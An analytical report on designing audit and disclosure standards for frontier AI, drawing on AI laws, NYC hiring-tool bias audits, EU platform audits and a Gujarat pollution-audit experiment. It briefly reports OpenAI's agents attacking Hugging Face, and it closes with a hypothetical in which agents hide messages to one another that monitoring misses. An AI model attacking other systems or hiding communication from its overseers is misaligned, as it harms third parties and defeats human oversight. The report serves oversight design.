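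According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill would have created a commission to publish standards for AI audits, with one set for legal compliance and another for systems that go substantially beyond it. The enacted law does not create a commission. Each auditor proposes its own benchmarks and methods when it applies for designation, and the agency considers existing standards when deciding whether the auditor qualifies. Two designated auditors could therefore test the same model differently, although the agency must try to align its criteria with existing audit standards to make results more comparable.

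AB 1405 sets stricter rules for auditors' conduct. Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law, starting in January 2029. They must keep the evidence behind their results for at least ten years. They can't audit their own work, and they can't assign anyone to an audit who had material responsibility for its subject while employed by the client in the previous 12 months.

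The law's most valuable rule for comparing audits is that the report must identify anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in "the evidence, information, systems, or access available". An auditor who asked for test logs and didn't get them would have to tell the client so. The public may never find out, because the auditor only has to give the report to the audited company. Licensed accountants can instead follow their profession's standards if their report covers the required subjects.

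California's rules would work better in combination with the Illinois law. California's AB 1405 requires auditors to disclose gaps but gives them no right to records. The Illinois law provides that right, though it doesn't require auditors to list the records they were refused. A firm that audited a developer under both laws could put the gaps in a single report, which Illinois law would require the developer to publish with permitted redactions.

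### Outside evaluation under the EU code

The EU relies more on its regulator. Developers of general-purpose models have had legal duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025, though they have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before then. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. It can demand information, request access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate the model. These experts therefore have a legal basis for requesting access that privately hired auditors lack.

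Signatories to the code also promise to use qualified independent evaluators alongside their own tests for models with systemic risk, with two main exceptions. A developer can skip outside evaluation if it can show that the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process. It can also skip outside evaluation if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, but it must then allow for the added uncertainty in its risk assessment.

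If a developer does not use outside evaluators, its Model Report must justify that choice. Otherwise, it must include the evaluators' available reports, subject to confidentiality. The Model Report must also include random samples of inputs and outputs from the developer's tests, so officials can judge some of the answers themselves instead of relying on a score.

These evaluators test models but, unlike Illinois auditors, don't have to give an opinion on whether the company followed its framework. Signatories also define their own tiers of risk and decide which tier is acceptable, so X and Y could write different thresholds in Europe too. But there, the AI Office receives both companies' reports and can question Y's threshold directly. Whether this makes assessments more consistent depends on how often the office challenges developers and whether it treats them alike.

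Meta declined to sign the code in 2025. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the AI Act, but it can choose how to show that it does. The AI Office may then have to compare a standard Model Report with documents in a very different form.

### Proposals in Congress and California

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three federal proposals as they stood in early December 2026, when none was law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would not override stronger state laws.

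| Proposal | Evaluation and disclosure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Federal evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Revised proposal, not law |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Proposal, not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

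The MONITOR Act could do the most to make conclusions comparable, because one agency would decide whether each model was fit for release, but its approvals would be only as consistent as its tests and thresholds. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators, working inside the companies, could ask each one for the same records, though most of the Act's measures would start only after 18 months. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding standards, so its evaluators could face the same difficulty as those in Illinois, who can establish what a developer did but have no common rule to judge it by.

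A fourth proposal could reduce what auditors receive. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would block state laws specifically regulating the development of AI models for three years. If Congress passed it in that form, it could suspend the Illinois audit requirement. Its sponsors had not formally introduced the draft, and a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

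Illinois already allows a developer to follow a federal law instead of the state's if the state agency finds the federal requirements equivalent or stricter and the federal law includes independent third-party audits. A federal law that relied on government evaluators instead might not qualify.

California may move sooner through the ASSURE Act (AB 1), which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December 2026 to amend SB 53. The bill has not passed either chamber. According to her office's summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), developers would have to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them. The state would assign evaluators to work inside companies that spend over $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development.

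The bill would also cover more models by lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the current one, according to *RTFB*, Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on the bill's text. Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill but expects its authors to fix its technical problems. The state's attorney general is a co-sponsor.

The bill was proposed partly because current rules let companies leave serious events out of their reports. Bauer-Kahan's office considers it unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents met SB 53's reporting threshold. Illinois law defines reportable incidents similarly, as certain deaths and injuries, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models deceiving their developer in a way that materially increases such a risk. Lawyers could dispute whether a break-in that injured nobody belongs in the last group. An auditor might therefore find that a company correctly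 reported no critical incidents in a year when its agents attacked another company.

The ASSURE Act would expand the definition to include such losses of control and require a report to the government within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. Auditors would then have a fuller official record to compare with the company's own log.

Assigning evaluators would also prevent developers from choosing those they expect to be lenient, though teams at different companies would still need a common list of records and tests.

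## Results of mandatory audits of hiring tools, online platforms and factories

Governments have already required outside audits in other fields. New York City set a fixed calculation for auditors of hiring software but let employers decide whether they needed an audit. The EU gave auditors of large online platforms broad access to evidence but few fixed benchmarks. Factory auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat had a standard measurement and a legal limit to compare it with, but many still reported false results.

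### New York's bias ratio

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

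For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 45 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.45 = 0.67. US employment regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a process disadvantages a group, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The New York law sets no minimum ratio. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), employers don't have to take any specific action after a bad result, although other laws prohibit discrimination.

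Auditors of frontier AI have nothing as definite as this formula. For *Code & conduct*, Groves (2024) interviewed auditors and other practitioners, some of whom praised the law for its straightforward procedure. The law also led some companies to adopt wider responsible AI practices. But auditors had trouble getting the data for the formula, and the law gives them no right to demand it.

### How the data can change the ratio

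Many applicants don't state their sex or race, and auditors leave them out of the calculation. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined 116 audits published between July 2023 and November 2024, and 83% of them lacked this information for some applicants. To see how much this could matter, they supposed that all the unidentified applicants belonged to one group. If *n* known members of the group applied, the tool selected *s* of them, and *x* applicants are unidentified, the group's true selection rate lies between these limits:

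s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

Suppose a tool selects 450 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, and another 200 applicants didn't state their sex. The reported ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.67. If all 200 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 300 / 1,200 = 25% and the ratio 0.56. If all 200 were women whom it selected, the rate would be 500 / 1,200 ≈ 42% and the ratio 0.93. The true ratio could therefore be on either side of 0.8, depending on the 9% of applicants who didn't state their sex.

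Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that these are extreme cases. On this assumption, 70% of the ratios they could test might really have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that unidentified applicants had the same mix of groups as identified applicants, the share fell to 28%. They recommend that auditors also report how many unidentified applicants the tool selected, which would narrow the range.

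The city prohibits auditors from guessing missing demographic data, but some of the auditors Groves interviewed reported inferring sex and ethnicity from names. One company assumed a 50/50 split between men and women. If an auditor splits both the applicants and the successful candidates this way, the ratio is always 1, however biased the tool is.

Pooling data can hide a problem even when every applicant's details are known. An employer may rely on an audit that combines its data with other employers' data. Suppose the company with a ratio of 0.67 shares an audit with several larger ones:

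| | Women selected | Men selected | Ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 30 of 100 (30%) | 45 of 100 (45%) | 0.67 |
| Other companies | 405 of 900 (45%) | 405 of 900 (45%) | 1.00 |
| Pooled data | 435 of 1,000 (43.5%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 0.97 |

Readers of a hiring-tool audit often can't tell how much of its data came from the employer that posted it. Gerchick and colleagues found that audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to include results from the same underlying analyses.

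Employers may also pool different kinds of job. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) describes a Stanford study of 4 million applications for 1,700 positions, all screened by one vendor's software. The averages across positions looked balanced. But when the researchers applied the four-fifths rule to each position separately, they found that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for at least one position where the software disadvantaged their group.

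Separate figures for each position would be more informative but noisier. If 50 men and 50 women apply and the tool has a 45% chance of selecting each applicant, one group's ratio will fall below 0.8 by chance about three times in ten. An auditor would need to report the uncertainty along with the ratio, which the law doesn't require.

Auditors can also exclude a group that makes up less than 2% of the data from the ratio calculation. In the city's worked example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.789, the only one below 0.8. Because these women are 0.7% of the applicants, one auditor could report this ratio while another excluded it and reported a minimum of 0.806 or higher. The second auditor would have to justify the exclusion and publish the group's selection rate, so readers could still calculate the missing ratio. The exception is reasonable because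 one selection can change a small group's ratio substantially. Selecting one more of the 17 women would have raised theirs to 0.90.

For tools that score candidates, the auditor compares the shares of each group that score above the median. This comparison can be a poor guide to outcomes if an employer uses a different cutoff. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 55 men and 45 women score above the median. The ratio of the women's share to the men's is 0.82. If the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, and they are 14 men and 6 women, the ratio of the shares interviewed is 0.43.

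Some audits used test data instead of data from real applicants. The law allows this when there is too little historical data, but the city has set no requirements for the test data. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit based on randomly generated scores and another whose data gave every group the same selection rate. Neither audit could show much about how the tool treats people.

Auditors disagreed even about which groups could serve as the comparison in the formula. No ratio should exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the rate of the most selected group, but 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1. Before a disclosure standard for AI tests takes effect, its writers should probably give several auditors the same data and check whether they calculate the same number.

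### Employers that publish nothing

An employer has to commission an audit only if its tool counts as an "automated employment decision tool", which means the tool is the sole basis for a decision, outweighs every other criterion, or overrules conclusions drawn from other factors. An employer that gives the software's score a weight of 40% and two other criteria 30% each needs an audit, but one that uses the same software and gives its score 30% and an interview 40% doesn't. Outsiders can't easily check these weights.

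For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers in autumn 2023. They searched for audits the way a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer.

| | Employers | Audit reports found | Notices to candidates found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

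The researchers could not say how many of the other employers had broken the law. An employer might have no such tool, have decided that its tool was exempt, or have hidden the report deep in its website. They called this uncertainty "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

Employers also have a financial reason to withhold a bad report. The law's fines can reach $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a published ratio below 0.8 could help rejected applicants win a far more expensive lawsuit. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the results.

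Selective publication could make hiring tools look much fairer than they are. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and half of the tools have ratios below 0.8. If 40 employers with good results and two with bad results publish them, readers see 42 reports, 95% of which are favourable. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports the students found were below 0.8, which fits this pattern but doesn't prove that employers withheld other reports.

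Those nine ratios can be consistent with the later finding by Gerchick and colleagues that 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8, because an audit can contain many ratios and the two studies covered different audits. The city's worked example has 23 ratios. If each had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others, about 42% of such audits would contain at least one ratio below 0.8. A company could honestly describe the same report as "98% of ratios above the threshold" or "fails the threshold", so a standard needs to specify how results combine into a conclusion.

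Old audits were also hard to use. The city has no central collection, and some employers replaced last year's report with the new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify the job roles for 62% of the audits. Without version numbers, they couldn't tell whether a year-to-year change in a ratio came from different software or different applicants.

### The comptroller's review

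The city relied mostly on complaints to enforce the law, and by September 2024 it had received none, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Applicants rarely know why a company rejected them, so they can't easily tell whether they have grounds for a complaint.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief financial officer and auditor, called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of them never reached the responsible department.

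The comptroller also checked the department's review of audits published by 32 companies. The department had found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The department had not used its own formal procedures or consulted the city's technology office. Two public bodies applied the same law to the same companies and got different results, which is fairly direct evidence that access to shared documents doesn't guarantee similar conclusions. The department never fully investigated the 17 potential violations, so some may not be real.

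Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations fully and one in part. The department declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

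Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, a larger budget and staff, and a new data analysis division, and that automated decisions are among its priorities.

### Audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to commission an independent audit every year. The act gives auditors much stronger rights than the New York law does. Platforms must give auditors access to all relevant data and premises, and must answer their questions. If an auditor can't examine something, the report must explain why.

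The European Commission also prescribes a template for the report. For each duty, the auditor gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". This format makes it easy to find the conclusions on the same duty in two platforms' reports, but many duties are too general for the conclusions to be comparable.

For example, platforms must process reports of illegal content in a "timely" and "diligent" manner. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 reports and decides 7,000 of them within 24 hours and 9,600 within a week. Two auditors see the same complete log and fill in the same template. Auditor A expects 90% of decisions within 24 hours and reaches a negative conclusion, while Auditor B expects 95% within a week and reaches a positive one.

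The platform has to tell the auditor which benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. Adopting them saves the auditor much work, but two platforms may then get the same conclusion for very different performance, as could also happen with Illinois developers, which write their own frameworks. An auditor who sets a separate benchmark can be stricter but may be less consistent with other auditors. Here too, common units would help even without a common pass mark. For example, every report could state the share of decisions made within 24 hours and within a week.

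Platforms choose and pay their auditors. The act prohibits fees that depend on the result and restricts auditors from selling the platform other services. It also limits a firm to ten consecutive years with one platform, though a firm can still hope to keep the client for that long. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) discusses concerns about "audit capture", in which platforms use their market power to influence auditors. The paper classifies auditors under contract to the audited company as second parties and reserves "third party" for organisations with no such contract.

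The act gives approved researchers a way to get platform data, which provides one check on these auditors. Hartmann and colleagues want journalists and civil society groups to have access too, and they want the AI Act to provide similar access. If an outside researcher finds a problem that the official auditor missed, the regulator has a reason to review the auditor's work.

### The Gujarat experiment

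Missing data or vague duties could explain auditors' conclusions under the New York and EU rules, so those cases can't show how much auditors' incentives matter. An experiment in Gujarat provides a better test. Highly polluting factories there had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report the results to the state's pollution regulator. The pollutants, units and legal limits were already standard, and the auditors could visit the factories and take the measurements themselves.

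Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 factories. They randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of a fee from the factory.
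- Independent technical staff repeated a random selection of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

The other factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Those auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit.

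Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Factories also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The largest cuts came from the factories that had polluted most, which were also the most likely to face serious penalties once the regulator knew their actual pollution levels.

These results are convincing because factories were randomly assigned to the two groups, which should therefore have been alike at the start. But each factory in the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how well randomly assigning auditors would work if factories still paid them, or whether rechecks alone would have been enough.

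| | New York hiring tools | EU platforms | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Employer or software vendor | Platform | Factory | Random assignment |
| Who pays | Employer or software vendor | Platform | Factory | Central fund |
| What the auditor measures | Fixed ratio, variable data | Compliance with many broad duties | Standard pollutants | Standard pollutants |
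| Random rechecks | No | No | No | Yes |

### Choosing and paying AI auditors

In Gujarat, false reporting was widespread even though the audits used standard inputs. The old reports looked very consistent, with most factories apparently within the limit. Similarly, if an AI law gave every auditor the same test logs but let developers choose and pay the auditors, the auditors might agree mainly because they all wanted to keep their clients.

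The results don't prove that AI auditors behave this way. Published assessments have included criticism of developers, and an assessor whose income depends on a reputation for rigour risks losing income by hiding a problem. But auditors can still hope for repeat business under New York's rules, which exclude auditors with a financial interest in the client, and under Illinois's, which prohibit payment that depends on the result.

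**Random assignment** would remove that hope, but it is harder for AI than for factories because few organisations can test whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon, while many can measure dust in a chimney. A regulator could keep a list of qualified auditors for each risk, exclude those with conflicts of interest and choose at random from the rest. If a list had only three names, however, a developer would soon know all of them, and an auditor might still hesitate to offend a company it expected to audit again.

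Assigning auditors would also make audits somewhat less thorough. METR's team at Anthropic can learn over months where the company keeps its records, while a randomly chosen newcomer would have to start again. One compromise is to let the developer keep its main auditor and have the regulator assign a second one to repeat a random part of the work. The ASSURE Act proposed in California would have the state assign evaluators, which was one of the four changes made in Gujarat. The Gujarat experiment can't show whether that change would be enough on its own.

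A central fund could work much as it did in Gujarat. Each developer would pay a fee set by the regulator, and the fund would pay the auditor whatever the result. If ten developers each needed a $1 million audit every year, the fund would have to collect $10 million a year plus its expenses. The fee would have to cover careful work, since a fixed payment gives auditors a reason to finish quickly.

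Money may not be the main pressure on AI auditors, though. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR worried that a harsh report might put off other companies, and a central fund wouldn't remove that worry. Auditors would also need a legal right to access records and models without the developer's invitation.

**Random rechecks** are probably the easiest of the four changes to adopt, because they don't require developers to give up their chosen auditors. Suppose an auditor expects to gain *G* by giving a client a falsely favourable report. A recheck happens with probability *q* and detects the false report with probability *d*, and the auditor then pays a penalty *P*. Lying doesn't pay, on average, if:

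q × d × P > G

Suppose a false report earns an auditor a repeat contract worth $1 million, the regulator rechecks 20% of audits, and each recheck detects half of the false reports. The penalty then has to exceed $10 million to deter false reports. Few small auditors could pay that, so the threat might not be credible. If better records raised the detection rate to 90%, a penalty of about $5.6 million would be enough. Rechecking half of the audits as well would lower it to about $2.2 million. The penalty could combine a fine with loss of the right to conduct audits.

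Disclosure rules affect *d* more than any other term in the formula. In Gujarat, someone could check an audit by returning to the factory and measuring the same chimney. Someone rechecking an AI audit needs the system configuration and the full test records. Without them, a dishonest auditor could blame any difference in results on a software update.

**Paying auditors for accuracy** is the riskiest change to copy. A second measurement of factory dust gives a fairly objective answer, but two honest AI auditors may use different prompts to bring out a model's abilities. Bonuses for matching the second result would give auditors a reason to use the method they expected the rechecker to use, even if they knew a better one. Bonuses would make most sense for work with a checkable answer, such as counting incidents in a log or scoring recorded replies, and least sense for judging whether a model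 is safe enough to release.

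## Who sets the disclosure standard and how it is kept up to date

The pollution auditors in Gujarat knew what to measure, in which units and against which limit, because the state had already decided. Nobody has done this for frontier AI. It would take three kinds of rule, all of which people tend to call "AI standards":

- A disclosure standard specifies what developers must hand over. For example, they must report how often a product helps with harmful requests while its safeguards are on, and keep every reply.
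- A performance standard specifies how well a system or company must do. For example, that rate must stay below 5%.
- An auditing standard specifies how auditors must work. For example, they must draw 1,000 requests from a private pool and report the upper 95% limit.

People can agree on how to report the rate before they agree on whether 5% is acceptable.

### Where the existing standards fit

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish ISO/IEC 42001, a performance standard for how a company manages its AI work, not for its models. ISO/IEC 42006 is an auditing standard for the organisations that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, and ISO (2025) presents it as a way to make these audits consistent. It covers certifiers' impartiality, competence and access to the client's documents. Its binding annex on audit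 time addresses a real problem, since some AI assessors get weeks and others days. But a certificate shows only that a company has a process for managing risk, and a company with an excellent process can still build a dangerous model.

ISAE 3000, the general assurance standard, applies to almost any subject. It requires practitioners to check that their criteria are suitable, but it doesn't supply the criteria. Two auditors could therefore follow ISAE 3000 and still judge the same developer by different criteria.

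In Europe, two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write "harmonised standards" at the European Commission's request. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that it reviews each standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal if it reflects the law. The Commission says elsewhere that a company following a listed standard then counts as complying with the corresponding legislation. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard for the AI Act, on quality management. The standard gained this legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers high-risk systems such as hiring software, so it won't determine what an auditor of a frontier model receives.

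The nearest thing to a general disclosure standard is a NIST draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), which proposes one template for datasets and one for models. The model template has eight main fields. It requires only the one that identifies the model, recommends the one on governance, and leaves the other six, including training and evaluation, optional. Anyone may write a "profile" that adds fields or makes optional ones compulsory for a particular use, but a profile can't weaken the template. A profile for medical data, for example, would probably require a privacy policy, while one for astronomical images wouldn't.

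The draft covers a model's architecture and parameters but not its filters, because NIST considers the documentation of whole systems too immature to standardise. The changes to the prompt and filter in the earlier chatbot example would therefore both fall outside the template. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the centre, an American advocacy group, objected to a similar gap in an earlier outline. The templates are also voluntary and meant for public documents. NIST plans to give the final version to the committees that write ISO standards, where it will be one of many contributions.

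In its *Outline* (2025), NIST promises only a general framework for testing, because "the field is developing too rapidly" for technical detail. As of the end of July 2026, NIST had published only the outline.

| Standard | Subject | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Managing AI in a company | Performance | In use |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifying companies against ISO/IEC 42001 | Auditing | Published July 2025 |
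| EN 18286 | Quality management under the AI Act | Performance | Legal effect since October 2026 |
| NIST documentation templates | Public facts about models and datasets | Disclosure | First public draft, July 2026 |
| NIST testing framework | Planning tests and evaluations | Mostly auditing | Outline, 2025 |
| ISAE 3000 | Assurance on almost any subject | Auditing | In use |

### Choosing a standard-setter

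The European project shows how hard it is to be both quick and inclusive. CEN and CENELEC originally had until April 2025 to deliver the AI standards, and the Council of the EU records a new deadline of August 2026. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final vote on a draft if the earlier consultation went well. Comments from the consultation would then have to wait for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this plan exceptional and temporary. Even so, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was still a draft in May 2026, and its *prEN 18282*, on cybersecurity, is planned for publication in January 2027.

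The speed makes the process less legitimate. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission for more openness about how these bodies work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Access to the finished text can also be a problem. ISO charges 159 Swiss francs for the 31 pages of ISO/IEC 42006. A developer can easily afford that, but people should be able to read a rule with legal force for free.

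Four kinds of organisation could plausibly write a disclosure standard for frontier AI:

| | Expertise | Speed | Risk of capture | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Few specialists | Slow | Lobbying | Strongest, because voters elect it |
| Regulator | Depends on pay and hiring | Moderate | Staff may hope for jobs in the industry | Strong, under powers from the legislature |
| Industry body | Best knowledge of current systems | Potentially fast | Highest, because members write their own duties | Weak |
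| Private board under public oversight | Can recruit from companies, auditors and universities | Fairly fast | Depends on who funds and appoints it | Depends on the public body above it |

No single body is good at everything, so it makes sense to divide the work, as American accounting does. The legislature would decide who has to disclose, to whom, and what happens if they don't. A private board would write the disclosure fields, and a regulator would approve or reject them and enforce the standard. A compulsory levy on developers should fund the board, because a company that donates can threaten to stop. California's working groups under SB 813 could supply some of the expertise, but they won't write a common standard.

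### An audit standards board and an inspector of auditors

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that one-off auditing standards are harmful because they multiply, contradict one another and go out of date. In less than a year, for example, ChatGPT got a new underlying model and gained the ability to read and produce images, so a standard written for the original would have missed much of the later product. They propose a permanent board that keeps revising audit methods and advises auditors on new cases, with working groups for fields such as medicine. Auditors would examine the whole development process, including how staff raise safety concerns. The board would issue guidance that regulators could adopt.

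Manheim and colleagues prefer principles to detailed rules because a company that must announce that it used a particular method will use that method and stop there, whereas a duty to be open about its methods leaves room for better ones. This argument is good for deciding how to test a model but weaker for deciding what to report, because two developers could both be open about their training and still count its computation differently. Manheim and colleagues accept that some minimum rules are necessary. The board could write detailed rules for facts, such as what to count and which logs to keep, and principles for judgements, such as whether the evidence is sufficient.

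A body modelled on the PCAOB, such as the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues want, would have the different job of inspecting AI auditors' work. It would need a statute, because a voluntary board couldn't force audit firms to open their files. The statute would also have to make auditors keep those files, a requirement Illinois doesn't impose.

The small scale of the field is another difficulty. The PCAOB inspects hundreds of audits a year, while frontier AI might produce only ten or twenty, done by a handful of firms. Most people qualified to inspect them would be former colleagues of the auditors. There are hardly enough specialists for two organisations, so at the start one could both write the standard and inspect the audits, but this would make it a single target for political pressure. Fixed, staggered terms for its members would help, though the recent upheaval at the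 PCAOB suggests that a determined government can still change such a body quickly.

### When public bodies should do the audit

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft, company accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. They derived three steps for deciding who should audit:

1. Judge how critical the audit is. This depends on how severe and uncertain the risk is, how hard it is to verify the company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. An auditor chosen by the company is suitable only if people understand the risk well and the test is standardised.
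2. Ask who has, or could efficiently build, the necessary staff, skills and access. A large volume of audits that don't involve sensitive information favours private firms.
3. Choose the type of auditor that fits both answers.

One paper on advanced AI concludes that public bodies should be directly involved in tests that concern critical risks, require access to a model's internals and involve sensitive information. Private auditors under public supervision could review governance and most security, and run standard tests through the model's ordinary interface.

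Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in the United States or the EU might need hundreds of auditing staff, and that testing for one threat could take up to a dozen people. If five developers each needed tests for four threats at the same time, the work could take 5 × 4 × 12 = 240 people. At the start of 2026, the whole field of outside assessors probably had a few hundred. The estimate is rough and assumes a US industry worth $25 billion, its size in 2024.

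Stein and colleagues compared how the nine regimes divide the work but not how well each one performs, so a common arrangement may still work badly. They do make the useful observation that public bodies in aviation and the life sciences used their continuing access to information to write more standardised guidelines, and over time left more of the auditing to private firms. A government could do the same with AI if it saw the auditors' files as well as the developers'.

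### Objections to a common standard

Standards can keep bad methods in use. If a law had required the easier version of the virology test, developers might still have to run it long after it stopped distinguishing between strong models. Lane (2026), in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, expects that AI standards will often lag behind the products they cover. This lag is a strong reason not to prescribe tests. It matters less for a rule that requires developers to describe whatever test they ran, but disclosure fields can also become outdated. For example, "number of attempts" doesn't mean much for an agent that works for a week and retries whenever it fails.

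Critics also say that checklists encourage companies to do the minimum. Manheim and colleagues point out that a numerical limit tends to become a target, because a company saves money by getting as close to it as possible. A disclosure field has no such limit, but a company can fill it with empty prose. This is easier when the instruction is "describe your safety culture" than when it is "attach the result of every attempt." Even minimal compliance with the second kind of instruction would give auditors more than most of them get now. The critics are right, though, that developers may stop volunteering whatever the form doesn't require.

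Small developers can fairly complain about cost. If the file takes $500,000 a year to prepare, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue and 10% for one with $5 million. State laws address this by placing most duties on companies above $500 million, but a small company can also build a dangerous model. A safer approach would be to require a short file from every developer and add requirements according to risk. A company that builds on someone else's model could refer to that developer's file instead of writing its own.

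Different users also need different facts. Manheim and colleagues give the example of an AI that designs objects, which should meet a higher standard for dental implants than for items in online games. A single form for both would be too long for the game studio and not detailed enough for the dentist, so the standard needs optional parts.

Disclosures in a common format would not solve the shortage of auditors. They would save time that auditors now spend negotiating and reformatting, but a legal duty to be audited would create more work than this saves. Stein and colleagues suggest that public bodies keep a pool of accredited outside experts to call on. Until there are more auditors, a law should probably cover fewer developers, because rushed audits of every company would be of little use.

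### A common core with additions

A design that takes these objections seriously could start with ten fields for every covered system:

1. The system configuration, including internal versions
2. Changes since the last audit
3. Training computation, with trial runs, pre-training and later stages on separate lines
4. A list of every safety test, including abandoned ones
5. The settings, logs and result of each attempt for those tests
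6. Incidents, under one definition
7. Release decisions, with dates and names
8. The access available to auditors
9. Anything else that could change an auditor's conclusion
10. A signed statement that the file is complete

Additions to the core standard would cover particular risks. One for biology might require human baselines, and one for agents might require a record of their permissions. As with NIST's profiles, an addition could make the core requirements stricter but not weaker. The board would decide when each addition applies, for example when a model passes a short screening test, so that developers couldn't exempt themselves.

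Under a "disclose or explain" rule, a developer that can't fill in a field would have to say why. British listed companies have long had a similar rule, "comply or explain", for their governance code, and some explain very little. The board could therefore allow only four reasons: the record doesn't exist, the law forbids sharing it, sharing it would be too dangerous, or the field is irrelevant. The developer would also have to name the claims that the auditor can't check as a result and, if the record is too dangerous to share, offer a safer way to see it.

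These explanations would also help the board. If eight out of ten developers can't complete a field, it is probably badly designed, but if only one can't, the auditor should ask that developer more questions.

Each edition of the standard would have a date, and every audit report would name the edition it used. The board would review the standard once a year, and any field would expire after three years unless the board renewed it. When the board changed a measure, developers would report results for both the old and new versions for one edition. If a model scored 60% on the old test and 35% on the new one, readers would know the difference came from the tests, not the model.

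### A capability that no field covers

Suppose that in March 2029 a developer notices that its agents can hide instructions to one another in ordinary-looking text, and that its monitoring software misses them. No field mentions hidden messages. The standard could handle the discovery like this:

1. Within 15 days, the developer describes it under field 9 and gives the logs to its auditor and the board.
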